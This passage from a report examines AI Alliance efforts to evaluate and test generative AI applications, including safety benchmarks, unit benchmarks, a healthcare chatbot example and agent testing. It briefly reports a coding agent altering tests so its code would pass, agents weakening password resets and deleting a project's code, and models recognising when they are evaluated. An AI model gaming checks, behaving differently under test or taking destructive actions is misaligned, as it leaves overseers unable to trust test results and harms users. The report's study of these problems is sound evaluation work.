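- leaderboards where developers could find relevant evaluations, see how popular open models scored and download the tests
- a reference stack, meaning a recommended set of programs for running the evaluators

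The AI Alliance's *Evaluation Platform Reference Stack* describes a stack of existing tools in which IBM's unitxt library defines the tests, EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness runs them, and a monitoring program such as Arize Phoenix records what happens.

The bank could use it to check its chatbot's model for hateful answers. Its developers would first describe the evaluation in unitxt by choosing test prompts, the wording used to present them to the model, and an evaluator to grade the answers, such as IBM's Granite Guardian. The harness would then send each prompt to the model, have the evaluator grade the answers, and combine the grades into a score. It also keeps a log and recovers from errors. After release, the same evaluator could check live answers one at a time, on machines that can handle the traffic.

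In unitxt, developers can define an evaluation declaratively, by describing its parts instead of writing a new program. The bank could therefore run an outside developer's evaluation on its private model without executing that developer's code, which is an advantage for a company with confidential data. The initiative admitted that some evaluators do not use unitxt and others do not run on the harness, but hoped that the stack would become popular enough to change that.

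The score depends on the evaluator's accuracy. Suppose the model gives 1,000 answers, of which 10 are hateful, and the evaluator catches 9 of these but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag about 59 answers, so the bank will see a rate of nearly 6 per cent when the true rate is 1 per cent. When bad answers are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them, so somebody has to read a sample of the flagged answers before acting on the score.

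### What existed by 2026

The initiative delivered much less than it had planned. In March 2025, the README for its code repository, the AI Alliance's *trust-safety-evals*, stated that only "skeleton" documentation was available and that code would follow soon. That sentence was still there in December, and the repository had no releases.

The AI Alliance's *SafetyBAT Leaderboard* ranks benchmarks, not models, by how closely their results agree with an aggregate of many benchmarks. This isn't what developers had asked about, but it helps someone who wants a cheaper substitute for an established test. It cannot show that the established tests are right, because benchmarks with the same blind spot will agree with one another. In August 2025 the leaderboard was running but had not been updated for nine months.

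By March 2026 the Alliance had divided the work among three projects. Evaluation Is for Everyone helps developers find and deploy ready-made safety evaluations. The Evaluation Reference Stack became a separate project, and a third project covers application testing. In February the AI Alliance's *Deployment of the Reference Stack Components* still offered mostly installation commands and links to other projects' examples, while its own examples were in preparation. By June the Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* described developer testing as the current focus, including small "unit benchmarks" for single application features.

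The main components worked before the Alliance recommended them, so a developer who followed its links in 2026 could run evaluations. The Alliance had hoped to add a common standard, but the field still lacked one. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* counts more than two dozen harnesses in use. It describes another project, led by researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich, among others, that translated results from 31 formats into a shared database of more than 22,000 model results. Translating results requires less of other teams than adopting the same tools would, and may be the more realistic aim.

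### How far to trust a safety score

The members who distrusted benchmarks had reason to. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant technical, epistemic and social shortcomings. It recommends that benchmark developers map what can and cannot be measured and use robust probabilistic metrics.

AILuminate, one of the more careful benchmarks, has limits of this kind. AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024) explains that its grades compare a model with a reference set of other models, so a good grade does not mean that a model is safe in absolute terms. MLCommons' *Technical Users* acknowledges that the benchmark's evaluator is subject to uncertainty and that the tests cover only single exchanges. They therefore don't show whether a customer could get an unsafe response from the bank's chatbot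 by persisting over twenty messages.

A newer difficulty is that models can often tell when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test item as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of early 2025, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline.

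The experiment measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in one. But a test score predicts how a model will treat customers only if the model behaves the same way in both settings, and developers can no longer assume that it does. The problem is worst for the risks the guide leaves out, since a model that resisted human control would have the most reason to behave well when tested. This uncertainty about test scores makes online testing more valuable to the bank, because it checks the model's behaviour in real conversations, though it catches only the faults its evaluators can detect.

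### Certification in Project Tapestry

Evaluation has a more demanding role in Project Tapestry because institutions there have to rely on each other's work. A provisional group called Evaluation Certification is to set the standard of evidence. The AI Alliance wants that standard to cover models, training pipelines, participants and claims of sovereignty. A diagram on the *work groups* page of the project's repository places certification after a participant has adapted the shared model to its own needs and before anyone deploys it. That is the right place for it because tuning can undo safeguards.

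The group's published task is one sentence long and names no tests or pass marks. An experiment from the project's alignment group suggests what good evidence might look like. In June 2026 a contributor with the username jneums submitted *Cultural-CPT validation harness + Egypt/Arabic pilot* (jneums, 2026), a trial of whether further training on culturally grounded text works. The contributor had registered the plan in advance and designed the trial to end in a decision to go ahead or stop, which makes a disappointing result harder to explain away. This was probably the experiment behind the negative finding on cultural training that the Alliance published in September. The model in that finding would have earned a certificate based on survey answers alone. The AI Alliance made closing the gap between survey answers and behaviour one of three workstreams for the project's next stage, from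 September to November 2026.

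## Testing AI applications as developers test other software, 2025 and 2026

A bank that follows the User Guide still has to write its own tests for invented overdraft fees, and few programmers have tested software that may answer the same question differently each time. In *Model Alignment and Software Engineering*, Wampler (2024) told a San Francisco conference in September that automated testing of probabilistic systems is "dang hard". He devoted a talk to the problem on 24 January 2025, and its slides linked to a website where the Alliance was writing a guide to the subject.

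### Why ordinary tests stop working

Wampler (2025), in *Generative AI*, started from test-driven development, a routine many programmers follow. They write a small test for a feature that does not exist yet, write enough code to make it pass, and rerun all the older tests whenever they reorganise the code. The routine depends on determinism. If the same input always gives the same output, a test that passed yesterday and fails today means that somebody broke something. (Wampler's example of a predictable result, sin(π) = −1, is a slip, since the sine of π is 0. A one-line test would have caught it.)

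This routine does not work well for generative models because their answers vary. Developers can reduce the variation by turning down the "temperature", a setting that controls how random the output is, but they cannot always eliminate it. Hughes points out in *Evals are measurements, not tests* that many production systems vary even at temperature zero because of how they run models at scale. Developers who switch to a new model therefore struggle to tell whether it improves their application or makes some feature worse.

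Netflix faced a version of this problem around 2008. The AI Alliance's *Testing Problems Caused by Generative AI Nondeterminism* quotes Adrian Cockcroft's reply to Wampler's slides. He said that Netflix's recommendations were different for every customer and changed with the catalogue, so its engineers had to invent new ways to test them. They computed plausibility scores and accepted results that scored well enough.

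Wampler told his audience that he had no finished solution, and the guide has developed since then but not quite reached one. In *How Can We Test Enterprise AI Applications?*, Wampler announced version 0.2.0, which added a working example and tools for producing test data. He probably wrote the announcement in the second half of 2025, since he said in it that the problem had become clear to him about a year before. By May 2026 the group had renamed the guide and extended it to agents. The AI Alliance's *Testing Generative AI Agent Applications*, as the guide is now called, still has many passages marked "TODO".

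### Isolating the model and checking its output

Most of an AI application is ordinary software, and developers can test that part as they always have. Wampler advises them to put the model behind an interface, a fixed set of requests and replies that the rest of the program uses to communicate with it. For a test, they replace the model with a test double, which returns the same prepared answer every time. A test double that always returns "refill request", for example, lets them check that the program sends the request to the right place.

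The AI Alliance's *The Venerable Principles of Coupling and Cohesion* recommends using stand-ins for the model even in tests of the whole application, unless the test concerns the model's own behaviour. This is good engineering and narrows the problem a lot, but, as Wampler conceded, it leaves the model itself untested.

Other software can check some of what a model produces. If a model writes code, a compiler can reject invalid code, a scanner can look for security holes, and handwritten tests can show whether the code does its job. Wampler would check a model's reasoning with a logic engine and its plans with planning software, or use those tools instead of the model. A simulator or laboratory test might check a proposed chemical. The AI Alliance's *External Tool Verification* extends the idea to data stores and web search. Where such a check exists, it is the most reliable of Wampler's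 techniques because the checker does not share the model's weaknesses, but a compiler cannot judge whether a reply to a worried patient is good.

### Unit benchmarks

Wampler proposed "unit benchmarks" for behaviour that no tool can check. Each covers one feature of one application, unlike an ordinary benchmark, which covers a broad subject with thousands of items. His example was a program that turns English questions into database queries. The developers would collect real queries from their logs, pair each with a question someone might have asked to get it, and give each common kind of query its own benchmark.

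The AI Alliance's *Unit Benchmarks* suggests tens of items for a simple feature, hundreds for an average one and thousands for a complex one, but says there are no firm rules. Cost limits the numbers, since a hundred benchmarks of a hundred items each need 10,000 model calls per full run. The group therefore advises running only the relevant benchmarks after a small change and the full set less often. Developers can save money by using a smaller model for daily work, but the final acceptance tests have to use the model that customers will get.

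A unit benchmark returns a percentage, so someone has to choose the pass mark. Wampler asked in January 2025 what it should be but gave no answer. More than a year later, *Lessons Learned Writing Unit Tests for Chatbots* (Wampler, 2026) listed "Decide what 'pass' means" as a step, again without saying how.

### The healthcare chatbot

The guide's main example is a chatbot for patients who want to contact their doctor's office. The group chose it as a "worst case design challenge" because patients can type anything and a bad reply can hurt them. The group warns readers never to use the program in real care.

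The simple version of the chatbot avoids much of the danger by showing patients replies that its developers wrote in advance, instead of the model's own text, in the cases that matter most. If a patient writes that she has been short of breath since starting a new medicine, the application sends her message to the model with instructions. The model returns a label ("emergency", "refill" or "other"), along with the medicine and the part of the body she mentioned. The application uses the label to choose the reply, which in this case tells her to call 911, the American emergency number. A refill request gets a different fixed reply.

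Wampler describes the model in this design as a sophisticated classifier. It recognizes the many ways people ask for a refill, which even small models do well, while the developers control the wording of the replies. He suggests that a first version only needs to classify each message and pass it to the right person or system. The model cannot invent medical advice in these cases, but it can still misclassify a message.

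To test the labels the group needed examples, and it had a model write them. The prompt for emergencies gave 16 sample messages about severe pain, swelling, breathing trouble and similar symptoms, and asked for at least 100 more with the correct labels. A model with 3 billion parameters rarely produced that many. The larger gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced more than the group had asked for. A second tool then asked a model to rate each pair of message and label from 1 (bad) to 5 (great). The AI Alliance's *The Healthcare ChatBot Example Application and Exercises* gives the ratings from one run:

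| Test set | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 0 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 168 | 191 |
| Refill requests | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 108 | 108 |
| Other messages | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 168 | 173 |
| All | 2 | 6 | 7 | 13 | 444 | 472 |

Three more items produced errors. About 94 per cent of the rated pairs got the top rating of 5, but the ratings assess the test data and don't measure how often the chatbot labels a patient's message correctly. The same model, gpt-oss:20b, both wrote and rated the pairs. Of the 28 pairs rated below 5, 23 were in the emergency set, where a mistake would matter most. The group also found refill requests among the emergencies, which its rating tool did not count as a fault.

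The sample messages also worry me less for what they contain than for what they leave out.

None of the emergency test messages describes a stroke, an overdose or suicidal thoughts, and nearly all use words such as "severe" or "trouble breathing". But a man having a heart attack may write only that his arm feels heavy. The chatbot also returns only one label per message, so a patient who mentions chest pain while asking for a refill may get the wrong reply. The group leaves handling messages with two requests as an exercise for the reader.

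### What a score can show

In the January talk, Wampler urged developers to learn some statistics and pointed them to Evan Miller's 2024 paper *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. An early version of *Statistical Tests*, the statistics chapter in the AI Alliance's guide, was little more than a list of things still to be written.

Suppose a chatbot labels 95 of 100 test messages correctly. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 100), or about 4 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 91 to 99 per cent. A second model that scores 92 per cent on a similar test may be just as good. A 3-point gap would be statistically significant only with about 520 items per model. If the true gap were 3 points, a test of that size would detect it only about half the time, and detecting it 80 per cent of the time would take about 1,060 items per model. Developers usually need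 fewer items if they give both models the same questions and compare the results question by question, as Miller recommends.

An average can also hide the failures that matter. Suppose patients send 100,000 messages, 1 per cent of them are emergencies, and the chatbot misses 2 per cent of those. Then 20 people in an emergency get the wrong reply. If the chatbot labels everything else correctly, its overall accuracy is 99.98 per cent.

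Unit benchmarks help here because emergencies have their own benchmark and score. But a chatbot that gets all of 100 emergency test messages right could still miss up to 3 per cent of real emergencies, and ruling out a miss rate of 2 per cent takes about 150 correct answers in a row. These calculations also assume that the test messages resemble what patients write, which is doubtful when a model made them up.

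### Models as judges

A program can easily check a label by comparing it with the right answer. For free text, Wampler suggested using an LLM as a judge. The test sends the patient's question and the chatbot's reply to a larger model, asks whether the reply is good, and fails if the answer is no. The judge's explanation helps developers find the fault. The larger model's price matters less because only the tests use it.

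Stack Overflow's *Who watches the watchers?* (2025) reports that judges favor wordy answers and whichever answer comes first, and are weak at judging mathematics and reasoning. Good judges exist for some tasks. Dünschede (2025) compared several with human ratings of a German webshop's chatbot and found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini agreed with people most consistently, and that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt. These results come from one shop selling seminars and may not carry over to medicine, but a team there can still test its judge by comparing its ratings with people's.

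Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* tells developers not to trust a judge until it consistently agrees with human ratings of 30 to 50 examples. This check takes little work and would quickly expose a bad judge. It is too small for the healthcare chatbot's emergencies, because a judge that agrees with people on all 50 examples could still disagree with them about 6 per cent of the time.

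The risk grows when models also write the test data. If a model does not recognise an understated description of a heart attack as an emergency, it will probably not write such a message, and will not notice the omission when it rates the set. By May 2026 the AI Alliance's *README for Testing Generative AI Agent Applications* advised readers to consider using a different model as judge. That helps, though two models trained on much the same text may miss the same cases. Majurski and Matuszek (2025) have models write factual questions from supplied documents, which gives the answers a source outside the model. A hospital could do the same with the written rules its nurses use to decide who needs urgent care, and have the nurses check the result.

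Experience in Singapore supports keeping such experts involved. The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) recommends using LLM judges "with skill and caution" and working closely with human specialists, and notes that a clinical application can tolerate fewer errors than a customer service chatbot. The foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025), a case study with the health technology organisation Synapxe, found fixed test sets inadequate for applications whose use keeps changing. A benchmark that a model wrote once, before any patient had used the chatbot, has the same weakness. The 2026 talk recommends adding real interactions to the synthetic ones, within the limits of privacy law in medicine.

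### Tuning until the benchmark passes

Wampler ended the January 2025 talk with the more radical suggestion that developers could train a model until it behaves well, instead of checking whether it does. In the test-driven routine, they would write a unit benchmark instead of a test, then "keep tuning" until the model passed.

The group has since softened this position. An early chapter, the AI Alliance's *From Testing to Training*, asked whether developers should abandon testing for something entirely new, though it kept a role for regression tests. The group's later *From Testing to Tuning* states that developers will still need unit benchmarks to show when a model needs tuning and whether the tuning worked. After each round of tuning, they would also have to rerun the benchmarks for all other features.

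The main danger is fitting the model to the test. If developers repeatedly tune a model until it passes the same 100 messages, it may learn little beyond those messages, and its score would then no longer predict how it responds to new patients. Developers usually guard against this by keeping a second set of messages out of the tuning and using it only for the final check. That set becomes less reliable as they reuse it, so they need a supply of new examples.

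The group is particularly interested in reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a program grades the model's answers and training favours high-scoring ones. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* warns that the method cannot help a model that never succeeds at the task, and that lucky guesses spoil the training. The healthcare chatbot has only three labels, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time, and its developers would need finer categories before using the method.

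The group expected easier tuning to be a major AI trend of 2026. But one large supplier has moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI's *Model optimization* says that the company's guidance on evaluation and fine-tuning is moving into legacy documentation. Developers of open models can still tune them with free tools, but the proposal is still only an idea, and the chapter has no worked example of it.

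### Testing agents

The simple chatbot cannot book an appointment. The AI Alliance's *Testing Agents* introduces a second version, ChatBotAgent, which can carry out multi-step tasks. It can make, change and cancel appointments, which must be on the hour, on weekdays other than common American holidays, with one patient per slot. Ordinary code, checked by ordinary tests, enforces these rules. For example, the program rejects a Sunday appointment if the model requests one.

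This covers the rules but not the conversation with the patient. An agent may call a model several times, use tools and change its plan, so a list of questions and answers no longer tests it properly. The AI Alliance's *Evaluating Agents* relies largely on Anthropic's post *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, which advises developers to start with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures and to check the final result without requiring a particular order of steps. It also recommends grading with ordinary code where possible, using a model for matters such as tone, and having people check the model's grading. A second model can play the patient in test conversations.

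The guide also refers to two measures of repeated success. Pass@k is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that it succeeds every time. If an agent had a 90 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, pass@5 would be 1 − 0.1⁵, or 99.999 per cent, while pass^5 would be 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Pass@5 may matter to a programmer who can pick the best of five drafts, but a clinic should look at pass^k because each patient needs the appointment to be right the first time.

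Developers often need to test agents in simulated environments, because a mistake in a live system can do real damage. The group lists tools for building simulations, and the Alliance's CUBE project aims to let developers run many agent benchmarks in one format. The section on testing an agent's individual skills, the part closest to unit benchmarks, still reads "TBD".

### Wampler's claims about models

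In January 2025 Wampler doubted that many models were good at writing powerful tests, though he thought they were reasonably good at writing code to pass them. Later accounts differ. *Agentic coding and agentic software testing go together*, a DeepLearning.AI letter, calls AI "quite good at writing tests", but also describes a coding agent that altered the tests to make them easier to pass. The testers in Ministry of Testing's *Testing AI-coded applications* found an agent's tests basic, incomplete and full of wrong assumptions, and thought their own prompts might have contributed. Both accounts describe practical experience and include no measurements. Wampler's remark now looks too sweeping, but teams still have good reason to prevent a coding agent from changing the tests that check its code.

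In 2024 Wampler predicted that general-purpose models "will always hallucinate", and expected developers to make up for it by combining models with other tools. The guide's simple chatbot reflects the same concern by showing predefined messages, which the AI Alliance says give the developers better control over poor generated replies. No test can confirm that models will always hallucinate, but a unit benchmark can estimate how often a model invents things in one particular application, which is what a developer needs to know.

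Wampler also argued in 2024 that AI worked best as an assistant, with people kept in the loop. He listed coding assistants among the uses where invented details are unacceptable. The teams described in the DeepLearning.AI letter often use coding agents that change code and run commands themselves, so automation in those teams, at least, has gone further than his advice suggested. His own technique of checking output with other tools helps explain why, since compilers and tests catch many of a model's mistakes before anyone relies on the code.

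The letter also gives good reasons to keep people involved. One agent opened a security hole in a live system by making password resets easier, and another deleted all of a project's code, which the team had backed up. Some of the agents' bugs took people weeks to find. A medical chatbot has no equivalent of a compiler to catch a missed emergency, so Wampler's older advice to let the model sort the messages and send the doubtful ones to a person still suits it.
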